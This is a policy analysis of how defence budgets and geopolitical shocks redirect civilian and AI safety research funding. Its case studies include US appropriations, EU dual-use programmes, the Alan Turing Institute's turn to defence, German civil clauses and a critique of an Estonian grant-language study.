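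Aid cuts do reduce some civilian research, because the aid budget pays for joint projects with poorer countries on subjects such as infectious disease and crop failure. Britain had cut aid once before, from 0.7 to 0.5 per cent of national income, and gave the pandemic as the reason. In 2021 that cut left UK Research and Innovation £120 million short of what it had already promised researchers, and it had to shrink or end projects that were under way. The AI Security Institute gets its money through the science department, so the 2025 transfer did not directly affect it. But ministers can only cut aid so many times, and if they want to repeat the move they will have to take money from another budget.

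### Loans

Governments can also lend for defence or borrow from a common lender. Security Action for Europe (SAFE) is an EU scheme that lends governments up to €150 billion. The European Commission borrows the money on the financial markets, where it pays less interest than many member states would. Governments have up to 45 years to repay and need not repay any principal for the first ten.

SAFE took ten weeks from proposal to law. The Commission relied on an article of the EU treaties that is meant for severe economic difficulties and lets the member states' governments act without the European Parliament's consent. Parliament challenged that choice in the EU's Court of Justice in 2025.

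SAFE loans are for buying equipment, mostly in joint orders by two or more countries. Eligible products include cyber defence and "artificial intelligence and electronic warfare". A ministry that buys an AI system with a SAFE loan could fund AI assurance by including tests of that system in the purchase. An AI safety institute studying models in general would have nothing to sell and no income to repay a loan.

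American defence loans go to companies. The *Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) from the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, requests $20 billion to support lending by the department's Office of Strategic Capital. The office may lend up to $200 billion, ten times that amount, because American budgets record only a loan's expected final cost to the government. If the $20 billion supports the full amount, officials expect to lose about ten cents on each dollar lent. This accounting makes loans look cheaper than grants, which cost their full value. It also steers money towards mines and factories, which might repay a loan, rather than research, which usually can't.

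A government's defence loan does not immediately reduce civilian research funding, but it may once repayments start, depending on what else the government is willing to cut by then.

### Wider eligibility for research funds

A government can open civilian-only research funds to military or dual-use projects without spending more. This is the slowest of the changes and affects researchers most directly.

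Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme for 2021 to 2027, has a budget of about €95 billion. Its founding regulation requires "an exclusive focus on civil applications". A project may develop something an army could also use, but its aim must be civilian. In January 2024 the Commission published a paper with three options for the next programme: keep that rule, drop it in some parts, or set up a separate fund for dual-use work. Two months later the German research ministry called for incentives for civilian and military institutes to work together, according to *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses at universities* (Altmann, Amaldi et al., 2025). In March 2025 the Commission announced that the European Innovation Council, which backs start-ups from the Horizon budget, would invest in dual-use technology.

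In July 2025, the Commission proposed a successor to Horizon Europe that would have €175 billion for 2028 to 2034 and allow dual-use projects. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must approve the proposal. Its funding depends on the EU's seven-year budget, which any government can veto. The new programme isn't due to start until January 2028, almost six years after the invasion and four after the Commission's paper.

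Many universities and laboratories also have their own rules, often written into their charters, that commit them to do research only for peaceful purposes. Germans call these civil clauses. A laboratory's managers can reconsider such a rule much faster than the EU can change a regulation. At DESY, a large physics centre in Hamburg, the directors began discussing in June 2024 whether to allow military research, and opponents soon launched a petition against it.

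Altmann and colleagues, who campaign for civil clauses, expect higher defence budgets to leave less public money for civilian research. They expect institutions short of money to then drop their clauses to qualify for military funds. The German university rectors' association worries that governments will move civilian funds to dual-use and military work. Supporters of opening the funds reply that strict separation wastes good ideas, because a civilian team with a useful result has nowhere to take it, and that Europe can't afford to pay for the same research twice.

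Simple arithmetic shows what is at stake for applicants. Suppose a fund has €100 million and receives civilian proposals worth €500 million, so it can finance a fifth of them. It then admits dual-use proposals worth another €100 million and picks the best from the combined pile:

success rate = 100 ÷ (500 + 100) = 16.7 per cent.

Civilian teams would get about €83 million, down from €100 million, if they were as successful as dual-use teams. The fund would need to grow by a fifth to make up the difference, which a larger budget for the next EU programme could allow. The calculation assumes that the dual-use proposals are new. If the same teams rewrite old proposals to mention a military use, the recorded civilian share falls, but the research may hardly change.

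In 2015 Japan's defence ministry began to fund university research directly for the first time. In 2017 the Science Council of Japan reaffirmed its 1950 and 1967 rejections of military research and asked for more civilian funding. Creating the defence fund did not take money from any civilian programme, but it gave universities with tight budgets a reason to accept military aims.

### New money outside the normal total

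A legislature can also vote money on top of the year's agreed total. The United States usually does this through a supplemental appropriation, an extra law that in practice needs 60 of the Senate's 100 votes. A procedure called reconciliation lets certain bills on spending, taxes and debt pass with a simple majority instead. The money in these bills is *mandatory*, meaning the law itself provides it, whereas ordinary defence money is *discretionary* and Congress has to approve it every year in an appropriations bill.

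The Trump administration first used reconciliation for defence in 2025. The Department of Defense's *DoD FY2026 Mandatory Funding Overview* asked for $113.3 billion, and Congress approved about $150 billion, according to Stars and Stripes (2026). For fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, the department asked for $1.45 trillion, including $350 billion through reconciliation. The White House usually gives the total as $1.5 trillion because it includes defence work in other departments, such as the Department of Energy's nuclear warheads.

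In the regular budget process, Republicans need some Democratic votes, and Democrats tend to ask for more civilian spending in return. The administration chose reconciliation to stop the defence increase from being "taken hostage", according to the White House's *Fiscal Year 2027 Topline* (2026), which also proposed cutting non-defence spending by $73 billion, or 10 per cent. Reconciliation takes no money from civilian research, but it lets the defence increase pass without the bargaining that has been one of the ways civilian agencies get increases.

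The $350 billion included $46 billion for what the Department of War calls sovereign AI infrastructure. The money would pay for government-owned computing centres in the United States and abroad, and for computers in shipping containers that troops could take into the field. The $46 billion is about 3,000 times CAISI's funding for 2026. The department's description covers computing capacity but not model testing, so public funding for AI could rise sharply without any increase for AI safety.

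Budget headings don't reliably show how much of the request was for research. About $100 billion of the $350 billion was in Pentagon-wide accounts for research, development, test and evaluation, but roughly $40 billion of that was for industrial supply chains, including $24 billion for rare earths and other critical minerals.

A geopolitical shock explains only part of the request for a $1.5 trillion defence budget. Trump called for that amount in January 2026, before the war with Iran, so the war did not produce the total. The war is also a poor test of how the United States reacts to an outside event, because it began with American and Israeli strikes. It did create a need to replace munitions. In the summer the White House asked for a supplemental appropriation with $67 billion for defence, to refill stockpiles and cover the cost of operations. Breaking Defense reported that neither chamber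 of Congress had found a way to pass it.

### The Senate's alternative and the outcome

Much of the resistance to the $350 billion came from Republicans. In June, senators of both parties doubted that it would pass. In July, the House adopted by two votes a $95 billion plan that included only $60 billion for defence. The Senate had not voted on any plan by the November elections (Mesa, *Trump pushes $350B military bill*, 2026). Democrats won both chambers and take over in January 2027. After the elections, House Republicans said the package was dead unless it came with spending cuts, according to an Axios report relayed by Political Wire (*Republicans Lose Hope in Reconciliation 3.0*, 2026).

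Members of Congress also objected to the method. The Pentagon's acting comptroller, Jules Hurst, had said that his department deliberately put critical priorities into the reconciliation request to gain more freedom over when and how to spend the money. The House Appropriations Committee, whose power lies in the annual bills, called the strategy "risky and uncoordinated", MeriTalk reports. Equipment that the armed forces buy every year needs annual funding, which a one-off law can't guarantee.

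The Republican leaders of the Senate Appropriations Committee published a counter-proposal, *Defense, 2027*, in November. It provides nearly $1.1 trillion and moves nearly $69 billion, about a fifth of the $350 billion reconciliation request, into the annual bill to make funding "stable, sustainable, and predictable". The money goes to missile defence, fighter aircraft and drones, among other things. MeriTalk's account of what the senators moved does not include the AI infrastructure.

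Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026) puts the Senate draft at $1.072 trillion. *Tracking FY 2027 Defense Appropriations, Reconciliation, and the Supplemental Request*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, gives the same total for the House's defence bill. The senators apparently made room by giving less to other parts of defence. For example, they would raise troops' pay by 3.6 per cent, where the administration had asked for 5 to 7 per cent.

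None of this was law in early December 2026. The House had passed three of the twelve annual appropriations bills and the Senate none, and Akin expected the Senate drafts to be only a basis for negotiation. A stopgap law was holding spending near the 2026 level until 11 December. Negotiators were working on another that would last into late March, according to Bloomberg's *US government shutdown talks intensify as Democrats seek limits on Iran*. The reconciliation bill appeared to have failed. Chris Coons, who is in line to chair the Senate's defence appropriations subcommittee, expected a final defence total "closer to a trillion than $1.5", Defense Daily reports.

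Some extra defence money might still pass with the stopgap. Democrats were offering to replenish munitions if Republicans accepted limits on offensive operations against Iran, and one Republican senator thought the deal was 90 per cent done. Another, Mike Rounds, told Jewish Insider that the extra money also had to cover "our AI funding shortfall, which is real". Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure* supports his concern, finding that all the money for equipment purchases within the $46 billion depended on reconciliation. The programme had no funding in earlier years either, so an ordinary stopgap would not fund it.

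Reconciliation is the quickest procedure on paper, and it needs only a simple majority. But in 2026 the president's own party could not agree on the sum, so reconciliation has been slower than amending the German constitution.

### Where a $100 million testing body would fit

Congress also has to decide whether each civilian programme counts as defence or non-defence. Party leaders negotiate a total for each category, so the classification affects which programmes compete with one another. The House Appropriations Committee's *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill* shows how much this can matter. The bill funds NIST, and therefore CAISI, out of a total that divides as follows:

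$77.341 billion = $7.234 billion defence + $70.107 billion non-defence.

The bill has a defence part, even though it doesn't fund the military, because American budgeting classifies spending by purpose as well as by department. In past years most of that part has gone to the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) for counter-intelligence and counter-terrorism. Smaller sums have gone to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls exports of sensitive technology, and to the National Science Foundation.

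Suppose Congress wants to create an AI testing body with a $100 million budget without changing the totals. It could put the body under either heading in this bill or in the Defense Department's bill.

| | Non-defence part | Defence part | Defense Department's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | $70.107 billion | $7.234 billion | About $1,072 billion |
| Share taken by the body | 0.14% | 1.4% | 0.009% |
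| Main competitors | NASA ($24.4 billion), prisons ($8.4 billion), National Science Foundation ($7 billion), weather and oceans ($5.9 billion), NIST ($1.3 billion) | FBI national-security work, some export control | Weapons, pay, maintenance, military research |

If the other programmes were all cut by the same percentage to fund the body, that percentage would be ten times as high in the defence part of the heading as in the non-defence part. On size alone, the non-defence part looks like the better place for the body.

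The House bill, however, would cut NIST by $547 million, or 30 per cent, and the National Science Foundation by $1.75 billion, or 20 per cent. A new testing body inside NIST would take almost 8 per cent of what was left, leaving less for the institute's other laboratories. The FBI as a whole would get $781 million more and the export-control bureau $215 million more. Congress could fund the testing body with about a tenth of those two increases without cutting either agency below its previous year's budget. Not all of that growth is in the defence part of their budgets, but legislators usually find it easier to trim an increase than to deepen a cut.

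The House figures are only one chamber's proposal. The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft provides $81.1 billion for the same agencies. It gives the National Science Foundation $8.8 billion, far more than the House does, and NIST $1.1 billion, slightly less. A testing body that depended on NIST would have a tight budget under either proposal.

Classifying the body as defence would shift the $100 million cost from NASA, NIST and the prisons to the FBI and the export controllers, without adding any money overall. NIST's other laboratories would therefore have a reason to support the change even if they found the classification unconvincing.

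The body's work would also have to resemble defence work. Testing whether a model helps someone build a biological weapon or break into a power company would probably qualify. Research on loss of control, or on whether a medical system is reliable, would be harder to justify as defence. Congress might well split the budget, as it does with the FBI's, and put $60 million for security work under defence and $40 million for everything else under non-defence.

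That split could then change the research without anybody deciding to change it. For 2027 the White House proposed 28 per cent more discretionary money for defence and 10 per cent less for everything else. If Congress applied those percentages evenly, the body's budget a year later would be

(60 × 1.28) + (40 × 0.90) = 76.8 + 36 = $112.8 million.

The total would have grown by about 13 per cent, while the money for loss of control and other non-defence work would have shrunk by 10 per cent. Security's share of the budget would have risen from 60 to 68 per cent. Congress is unlikely to apply either percentage so evenly, but if defence spending keeps growing faster than non-defence spending, security's share will tend to rise.

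## How ministers and legislators redirect research institutions

A government that wants more defence research may get it most quickly from an existing civilian institute. Ministers can turn such an institute toward defence without changing its budget. Whether they succeed depends on who controls the institute's money and appointments, and on what legislators and researchers can block.

### Policy windows

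The American political scientist John Kingdon studied why governments suddenly take up subjects they have ignored for years. For *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he drew on 247 interviews with officials, congressional staff, lobbyists and others who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. He concluded that a policy gets its chance when, at the same time, people in power see a problem, specialists have a workable proposal ready, and the politics are favourable, for example because a new government has taken office or the public mood has changed.

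Kingdon called such a moment a policy window. Windows tend to close quickly because attention shifts, sympathetic officials leave, or a first measure makes the problem look solved. Drafting and costing a programme can take years, so the programmes that gain from a shock are mostly ones designed beforehand, which their supporters then present as the answer to the new problem. In Kingdon's example, the same advocates promoted public transport in American cities first as a cure for traffic jams, then for air pollution, and later for the energy shortage.

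The theory predicts that a geopolitical shock will help an AI safety programme only if supporters can connect the programme to the threat. After a cyberattack by a hostile state, a costed plan for testing whether models help hackers would be well placed to win funding, whereas research on loss of control would probably have a better chance after an AI incident.

The theory's weakness is that almost any successful proposal seems in hindsight to have arrived during an open policy window. A fairer test is to list the proposals circulating before the shock and see which ones ministers adopted.

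### Control without a new budget

Ministers can redirect an institute in several ways without changing its total funding. The simplest is to send a letter asking for the change. The letter may have no legal force, particularly if the institute is a charity with its own trustees, but the trustees know that the institute depends on government money. A funder can also attach conditions to a grant, such as a new governing structure or a delivery plan, and withhold later payments if the institute does not meet them. A review can help justify either step, since the funder writes the questions and decides when to ask them.

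Appointments take longer to have an effect. A new chief executive brings different contacts and hires different people, and a board with members from the armed forces will judge proposals differently from a board of university professors. In 2020 Japan's prime minister, Yoshihide Suga, refused to appoint six scholars whom the Science Council of Japan had nominated as members. The council had reaffirmed its rejection of military research three years earlier. Suga gave little explanation, so critics could suspect a political motive but not prove one. In 2025 Japan's parliament passed a law turning the council into a separate corporation from October 2026, with auditors appointed by the prime minister.

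In Britain, the Higher Education and Research Act 2017 requires ministers to have regard to the Haldane principle, under which experts judge individual research proposals on their merits. Ministers can still set broad priorities, such as more defence research.

### The Alan Turing Institute before the letter

The Alan Turing Institute is Britain's national institute for data science and AI. David Cameron's government set it up in 2015, and its remit was extended to AI two years later. It is a charity, legally independent of the government, but the government provides most of its money.

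Doubts about the Alan Turing Institute's performance were official by 2023. EPSRC's *Quinquennial Review of The Alan Turing Institute* (2024) reports the findings of a panel of outside experts who spent eight months examining the institute for its main funder, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, part of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI). The panel found strong evidence of high-quality research but was worried about governance, strategy, finances, day-to-day operations and relations with the rest of British AI research. Some universities saw the institute as a competitor, and some researchers thought a single university could have done its work, though the panel also heard the opposite view. Financial oversight was too weak to show how the institute spent all of its public money.

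The panel recommended continued funding on four conditions: a new governance structure, a clearer account of what the institute's new strategy would do, a business plan, and a five-year financial plan. The three "grand challenges" of the strategy, Turing 2.0, were defence and national security, the environment, and health care, and the panel supported all three. Defence was therefore already one of the institute's priorities in 2023.

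In 2024 the council awarded the Alan Turing Institute £100 million in core funding over five years, or £20 million a year. The institute's total income in the year to March 2024 was £45 million, according to Civil Society's *Commission assesses restructure concerns at Alan Turing Institute*. Core funding covers costs such as management, legal services, computing and rent, so losing it would also have endangered projects that others paid for.

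The Alan Turing Institute began to shrink its programme before any minister told it to favour defence. In late 2024, 93 employees signed a letter saying they had no confidence in its leaders. The following March the chief executive, Jean Innes, announced a shift to "a small number of problems", and in April the chief scientist, Mark Girolami, said only 22 of 104 projects would go forward. Westminster Brief's *Science and Innovation* (2025) records that a minister told the House of Lords in May that the institute was handling this realignment internally.

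### The demand and the reply

In early July 2025 Peter Kyle, the science and technology secretary, wrote to Doug Gurr, the chair of the Alan Turing Institute. The BBC's *Minister tells Turing AI institute to focus on defence* reported that Kyle wanted the institute to "prioritise its defence, national security and sovereign capabilities" and suggested a leadership team to match. (Sovereign capabilities are AI systems and skills that Britain controls itself.) He said the institute should keep the money it needed to carry out its reforms, but further investment would depend on "delivery of the vision" in his letter, and he might review the longer-term funding in 2026. He also expected the reforms to make the institute less dependent on government money from the financial year 2026–27.

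Kyle wrote in his letter that the institute's existing "non-defence activity would need to be reoriented", according to Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute refocuses on security following Peter Kyle intervention*. This does not necessarily mean closing projects, but a project on heart disease is hard to reorient toward defence.

Staff complained to the Charity Commission, which regulates English charities, that the institute was at risk of collapse. They blamed their own managers as well as Kyle, accusing them of misusing public funds and creating a "toxic internal culture" (Technology Magazine, *Alan Turing Institute Faces Backlash Over Defence AI Push*). By then the institute had told about 50 of its more than 400 employees that they might lose their jobs.

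Innes and Gurr replied to Kyle on 15 August, agreeing to "step up" defence work and strengthen board-level ties with the defence and security services, according to Times Higher Education's *Turing to 'step up' defence work after government pressure* (2025). They promised to continue work on health and the environment where it served the government's missions or the interests of private and philanthropic funders. In a separate letter, Gurr maintained that defence should not be the institute's "sole focus".

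Within a few weeks Innes had announced her resignation and Kyle had moved to another post in a cabinet reshuffle. Employees still wanted a complete change of leadership, according to Times Higher Education's *UK's AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics* (2025). Members of the House of Lords asked about reports that universities were threatening to sue over cancelled partnerships. Lord Vallance, a science minister, replied in a written answer that the institute was an independent legal entity, although his department had told it what to work on two months earlier.

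### From three priorities to one

In October 2025 the institute launched a research programme covering defence and national security, the environment, and health, the same three subjects as in 2023 (Horton, 2025, *New Turing Programme Aims to Harness AI for National Priorities*). The institute had closed, completed or spun out 78 projects that did not fit. A new project would develop tools to protect energy, transport and other essential services against cyberattacks. The board had also asked Blythe Crawford, a former Royal Air Force commodore, how the institute could best support the government's plans for AI in defence and intelligence.

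That month a member of the House of Lords asked how the government would protect the institute's non-defence research from the cost of the new cyber project. Replying for the government, Lloyd (2025), in *Alan Turing Institute*, listed the three grand challenges and welcomed Gurr's commitment to "doubling down" on defence. She did not offer a minimum budget for the other two challenges.

UKRI went further in April 2026, giving the Alan Turing Institute until September to produce a plan. An independent panel had found scientific excellence at the institute but judged its strategic alignment and value for money "not yet satisfactory", according to UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*. The panel recommended a single mission "with national resilience, security and defence at its core", external scientific scrutiny, and board seats for important stakeholders. Gurr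 left at about the same time to chair the competition regulator, according to Research Live's *Value for money at the Alan Turing Institute ‘not yet satisfactory’*.

The new chief executive, George Williamson, came from the government unit that builds equipment for Britain's spy agencies. In October 2026 he said the institute's main focus would be "national resilience", including guarding critical systems and detecting disinformation by hostile states. At the end of November, a further review found "positive progress" on value for money, according to Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026).

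The phrase "national resilience" may also affect whether the institute's funding counts towards Britain's NATO spending pledge. Britain has promised its allies that it will spend 5 per cent of national income on defence by 2035, of which up to 1.5 per cent can be broader security spending. When journalists asked in 2025 whether money for the institute would count, Downing Street did not answer directly, but said that the 1.5 per cent would include investments in the "overall resilience of our society".

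None of this has made the institute a likely place for research on loss of control. It had worked on responsible AI and ethics, but Helen Margetts, who directed its public policy programme, left that post in June 2025, before Kyle's letter (Pearson, *The Risk of Inequity is Always There, Wherever You've Got AI*). Williamson doubts that AI could wipe out humanity and says he has seen no convincing evidence for the probabilities some in the industry give (Stan, 2026, *UK can't rely on AI that could be switched off*). AISI does most of Britain's work on that risk.

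### Sovereign capability against civilian research

The government justified the new direction by arguing that the institute did too many things and that Britain needed AI under its own control. On the first point, Vallance (2025), in *Alan Turing Institute*, told Parliament that the institute needed to move from "a broad portfolio of projects toward a more focused model". The second argument became more persuasive in June 2026, when the US government temporarily blocked foreign access to Anthropic's best models. Williamson cited the risk of losing access when he argued that Britain should not depend solely on systems that others could switch off.

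But the argument for sovereignty applies beyond defence. Williamson himself named health care among the areas that now rely on AI, and a hospital that loses its diagnostic software has the same problem as an army that loses its maps. Williamson accepts that the institute can't match the large companies' spending and proposes smaller, nationally owned models for start-ups instead. That is sensible given the budget, but these smaller models would not replace the ones that Washington blocked.

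Critics replied that Britain already had organisations for this work. In Lib Dem Voice's *The UK Government must rethink its AI R&D*, Christian de Vartavan, who heads a blockchain consultancy, pointed to the armed forces' own AI centre, a defence innovation body with a protected budget, and AISI. He thought that if the government needed another organisation, it should have founded a separate institute, because defence research requires security clearances and protected computers that a civilian institute lacks. He argued that converting the Turing would deprive Britain of research on health, the environment and public policy.

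The point about duplication is weaker than it looks, because one of the centres on de Vartavan's list is the Turing's own defence AI research centre, which it runs with the Ministry of Defence and the intelligence agencies. The institute therefore had some of the clearances and contacts he thought it lacked. Expanding an existing group is also usually quicker than starting a new organisation.

His concern about civilian research is harder to dismiss. How much Britain lost depends on whether somebody else took over the abandoned projects. The institute's figure of 78 doesn't show this, because it includes projects that finished or moved elsewhere as well as those that closed. If the critics quoted in the 2023 review were right that universities could have done much of the work, the loss may be modest. But a university would still need a grant to do it, and Kyle's letter set aside no money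 for that.

### How far earlier doubts explain the change

UnHerd (2025) blamed the institute's crisis largely on its own record, especially its small influence on British AI and its failure to prepare the government for major advances. The order of events supports part of this view.

| | Before Kyle's letter | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | Plan to drop 82 of 104 (April 2025) | 78 closed, completed or spun out (October 2025) |
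| Leadership | 93 staff declare no confidence (late 2024) | Chief executive resigns (September 2025), chair leaves (2026) |
| Priorities | Defence, environment and health (2023) | The same three (October 2025), then national resilience as the main focus (2026) |

After the letter, the institute ended slightly fewer projects than it had previously planned to. The two figures may not cover the same projects, but they are no evidence that Kyle's demand increased the number of closures. The leadership was already in trouble, and earlier doubts about the institute can explain most of the upheaval of 2025.

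Wanting a more focused institute doesn't explain the choice of defence, because a minister with that aim could have picked health, where the National Health Service has a great deal of data. The 2023 panel asked for better management of three priorities, while the 2026 panel wanted a single mission centred on security. Kyle made his demand by letter between the two reviews, when he ran the department that funds UKRI. The second panel was independent, but its recommendation is not strong evidence that experts would have reached the same view without the letter.

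It is less certain that a geopolitical shock caused Kyle to choose defence. He wrote days after Britain had accepted the new NATO target, and the government had just published a defence review that called for more AI and autonomy. Both the target and the review were responses to Russia's war and to doubts about American protection. But Russia had invaded more than three years earlier, and Labour had come to power only a year before the letter with a policy of tying research money to its priorities. The choice was not purely Kyle's personal preference, since his successor's department kept to his demand after he left. Most likely, the institute's weakness made it easy to redirect, and the threat to Europe helped steer it towards defence.

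Kingdon's theory fits this sequence well. The institute already had a defence programme, so Kyle could expand it. Its other two programmes had proposals of equal standing in 2023, but neither was a plausible answer to the problem that worried ministers in 2025.

### Congress and the proposed science cuts

American legislators have more power than British ones to protect a research agency, because Congress writes the budget itself. For fiscal 2026 the Trump administration proposed cutting the National Science Foundation's budget by 57 per cent, from $9.1 billion to about $3.9 billion, but Congress gave it $8.8 billion.

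FedScoop's *House, Senate lawmakers ignore requested Trump cuts at key science agencies* reported that other agencies did similarly well when negotiators released the text in January 2026. NASA received $24.4 billion, a slight decrease, although the administration had wanted to cut its budget by 24 per cent. The Department of Energy's Office of Science gained $160 million instead of losing $1.1 billion, and NIST got a small increase. Negotiators were also cautious about defence, raising the budget of the agency that looks after nuclear warheads by about 5 per cent when the White House had asked for nearly 25.

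Republicans controlled both chambers, so party loyalty did not decide the matter. A spending bill needs Democratic votes in the Senate, and research agencies spend money in nearly every state. Supporters of civilian science also appealed to security. Republicans justified the moon programme as a way to counter the Chinese Communist Party, and Gil Ruiz of the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group, said that research was essential to American "prosperity and security". A sense of foreign threat can therefore help civilian agencies protect their budgets, even though it can also help defence agencies take money from them.

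The administration proposed the cuts after a change of government, not in response to a geopolitical shock, so the outcome is evidence of how Congress treats cuts to science in general. A war could make legislators more willing to accept such cuts. The House's proposed cut to the National Science Foundation for 2027 is less alarming than it seems, because the House first proposed about the same budget for 2026 and then agreed to a much larger one.

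Congress can only partly protect research institutions, even when it votes the full amount. It sets an agency's total budget and some of the main allocations within it, but officials choose most of the individual grants. The National Science Foundation cancelled more than a thousand existing grants in 2025, long before Congress settled the next year's budget. When legislators defend last year's budget, they also preserve its priorities, which does little to help a body as new and small as CAISI.

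### Civil clauses

Researchers can also resist if their institution has already committed itself to civilian research. In Germany, these commitments are called civil clauses. They date back to the Technical University of Berlin, which opened in 1946 under Allied occupation and deliberately broke with its past of supplying weapons research to the Nazis. About 70 German universities and institutes now have such a clause. Most are voluntary declarations, as Altmann and colleagues note, and they rarely carry a penalty.

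A civil clause restricts the purpose of research more than its content. A computer scientist at a university with such a clause could study how to stop image-recognition software from being fooled by altered road signs, and publish the method. An army could then apply the method to drones. The clause should still prevent the army from commissioning the work. A commission would also give the army influence over the research questions and perhaps over publication.

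Pressure on the clauses has grown since Russia's invasion. In 2024 an expert commission that advises the German government proposed ending the separation of civilian and military research. That summer Bavaria passed a law that forbids civil clauses and can oblige universities to cooperate with the armed forces when national security requires it. Few if any Bavarian universities had a clause, so the law mainly stops them from adopting one. Early in 2025 opponents, including a teachers' union, challenged the law in the state's constitutional court, arguing that it violates academic freedom.

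The coalition that took office in Berlin in May 2025 promised to remove obstacles to dual-use research and to cooperation between civilian and military researchers. It cannot simply abolish the university clauses that restrict military research, because Germany's sixteen states are responsible for universities. But it can offer money that a university with a strict clause would have to refuse.

How firmly a clause holds depends on who can change it. The directors of DESY, the physics laboratory in Hamburg, could reconsider its clause themselves. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is bound by a 1953 international treaty, which says that it "shall have no concern with work for military requirements". Every member state would have to agree to change that.

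## Whether research really changes or only its description

Pressure from ministers or a change in funding can lead researchers to relabel their work, which means describing the same work in new terms so that it qualifies for new money. Suppose a university group studies why image-recognition software fails in bad weather, on a grant for safer self-driving cars. A war breaks out nearby, and the research council begins to favour projects that strengthen national resilience. The group might change its research by hiring a radar engineer and testing military drones, or it might run the experiments it had already planned and call them research on resilient defence systems.

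Other researchers can lose out in either case. A neighbouring group that studies errors in cancer scans may fail to renew its grant, or its best programmer may leave for a better-paid defence project. Economists call this crowding out, the loss of civilian research because defence takes its money, people or equipment.

Grant titles and abstracts are the easiest evidence to collect, but on their own they can't separate new work from relabelled work.

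| Evidence | New work | Relabelled work | Civilian work crowded out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of applications | Changes | Changes | Civilian topics become rarer |
| Staff and equipment | New skills and machines | Same as before | Civilian groups lose some |
| Methods in later papers | Change | Stay the same | Fewer papers on civilian topics |
| Civilian budgets | May not change | May seem to shrink while the work continues | Shrink, or grow less than in similar countries |

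### How Gao and Ding scored Estonian research

Estonia borders Russia and belongs to NATO and the EU, so the war that began in eastern Ukraine in 2014 raised fears for its security without involving it in the fighting. Gao and Ding took 17,952 project records covering 2000 to 2019 from the national research database, 11,555 of them from before 2014. The records include grants from the EU and private funders as well as the Estonian state, so they reflect more than the government's choices.

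To recognise war-related language, Gao and Ding collected 5,449 abstracts from OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly work. These abstracts were about war, security crises or technologies useful in either. Gao and Ding paired each one with an abstract from the same field and year that was not about war. Without the pairing, ordinary engineering terms might have counted as signs of war because engineers write many of the papers about it.

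The scoring has four steps:

1. Turn every text into a list of numbers, one for each word or two-word phrase. A term gets a higher number if it is frequent in that text and rare in the others.
2. Average the lists for the war-related abstracts, and separately for their matched partners.
3. Subtract the second average from the first. The result is a direction that points from ordinary research language toward war-related language.
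4. Measure how closely each project's list lines up with that direction. The score can run from −1 to 1, and a positive score means that the project's wording is closer to the war-related abstracts.

Gao and Ding repeated this for explicit war language, dual-use technology, and eight fields such as computer science, energy and medicine, so a project on secure networks can score high on dual use without mentioning soldiers.

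### What changed after 2014

Gao and Ding averaged the scores for each year and allowed the trend to break in 2014:

average score = *a* + *b* × (years since 2000) + *c* × (1 from 2014 on, 0 before) + *d* × (years since 2014, 0 before).

Here *c* measures a jump in 2014 and *d* measures a change in the yearly slope. For dual-use language *d* was 0.0003, so after 2014 the average score gained about 0.0003 more each year than it would have on its earlier trend. That is tiny on a scale from −1 to 1, but the yearly averages were also tiny, ranging from 0.0056 to 0.0108 with a mean of 0.0085. By 2019 the extra slope had added about 0.0015, or 18 per cent of that mean.

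Another of their measures is the share of projects with a dual-use score above the level that only the top tenth exceeded before 2014. That share grew by 0.6 percentage points a year more than its earlier trend, which put it three points above the trend by 2019.

Explicit war language did not rise. Its slope fell slightly, by 0.0003 a year, although that estimate is less certain. The dual-use score rose first in larger projects. When Gao and Ding weighted each project by its funding, the score jumped by 0.0031 in 2014 and then continued on its old slope, whereas the unweighted average climbed gradually. Among the eight fields, computer science rose the most between the two periods, from 0.0072 to 0.0091. Energy and engineering came next, while materials and life science fell.

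### Does the Estonian study rule out relabelling?

Gao and Ding conclude that the threat affected Estonian research "through capability development rather than administrative relabeling". Their main evidence is the contrast between the two kinds of language. If scientists had presented old projects as war research, war-related words should have become more common.

That excludes only the crudest relabelling. Scientists applying to a civilian research council have little reason to mention weapons. Terms such as "cyber" and "resilience" are more likely to win the grant, and they are closer to the technical language that the dual-use score measures. The contrast is also weaker when projects are weighted by funding, because explicit war language then jumped in 2014 as well, though the evidence for that jump is thin. Most importantly, Gao and Ding had no data on methods, staff or results, so an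 abstract that changed because the experiments changed gets the same score as one rewritten to please a funder.

It is also uncertain whether the war caused the change in language. The trend model has only 20 annual observations, six of them from 2014 onward. The dual-use score started high, fell in 2004 and was already recovering when the war began, and a straight line fits that pattern badly. For example, a score might stand at 10 from 2000 to 2003, drop to 6 in 2004, and then climb by a third of a point a year to reach 9 in 2013. A line fitted to those fourteen years would slope slightly downward. If the score kept climbing at the same pace, *d* would be clearly positive, even though nothing new happened in 2014.

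The series is least reliable in its early years, because the database was expanding quickly until about 2004. Some of the later recovery may reflect an earlier shock, the cyberattacks on Estonia in 2007, after which the country built up its cyber-security institutions.

The jump among large projects may have come too soon for the war to have caused it. Fighting began in the spring of 2014, and applicants for many projects that started that year would have written their proposals before then. The EU's Horizon 2020 research programme also began in 2014, and its new priorities could have changed the wording of large projects even without the war.

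The result for computer science has a similar problem. Its score shows no upward trend after 2014, so the difference between the periods may come largely from growth before the war. Machine learning was also expanding worldwide. Gao and Ding have no control country, such as a small EU state far from Russia, to show how much of Estonia's change also happened elsewhere.

Their strongest estimates concern each project's highest score among the eight fields, which rose by 0.0014 a year more than before. Yet no single field shows a clear rise after 2014. Missing text might explain part of this, since fewer records had an abstract in the original language after 2015. Each word affects the scores more in a short text, so the scores vary more and the highest of the eight goes up even if the average does not. Missing text is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, because Gao and Ding adjust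 for missing abstracts and text length in their project-level estimates, and the share of records with an English abstract held fairly steady.

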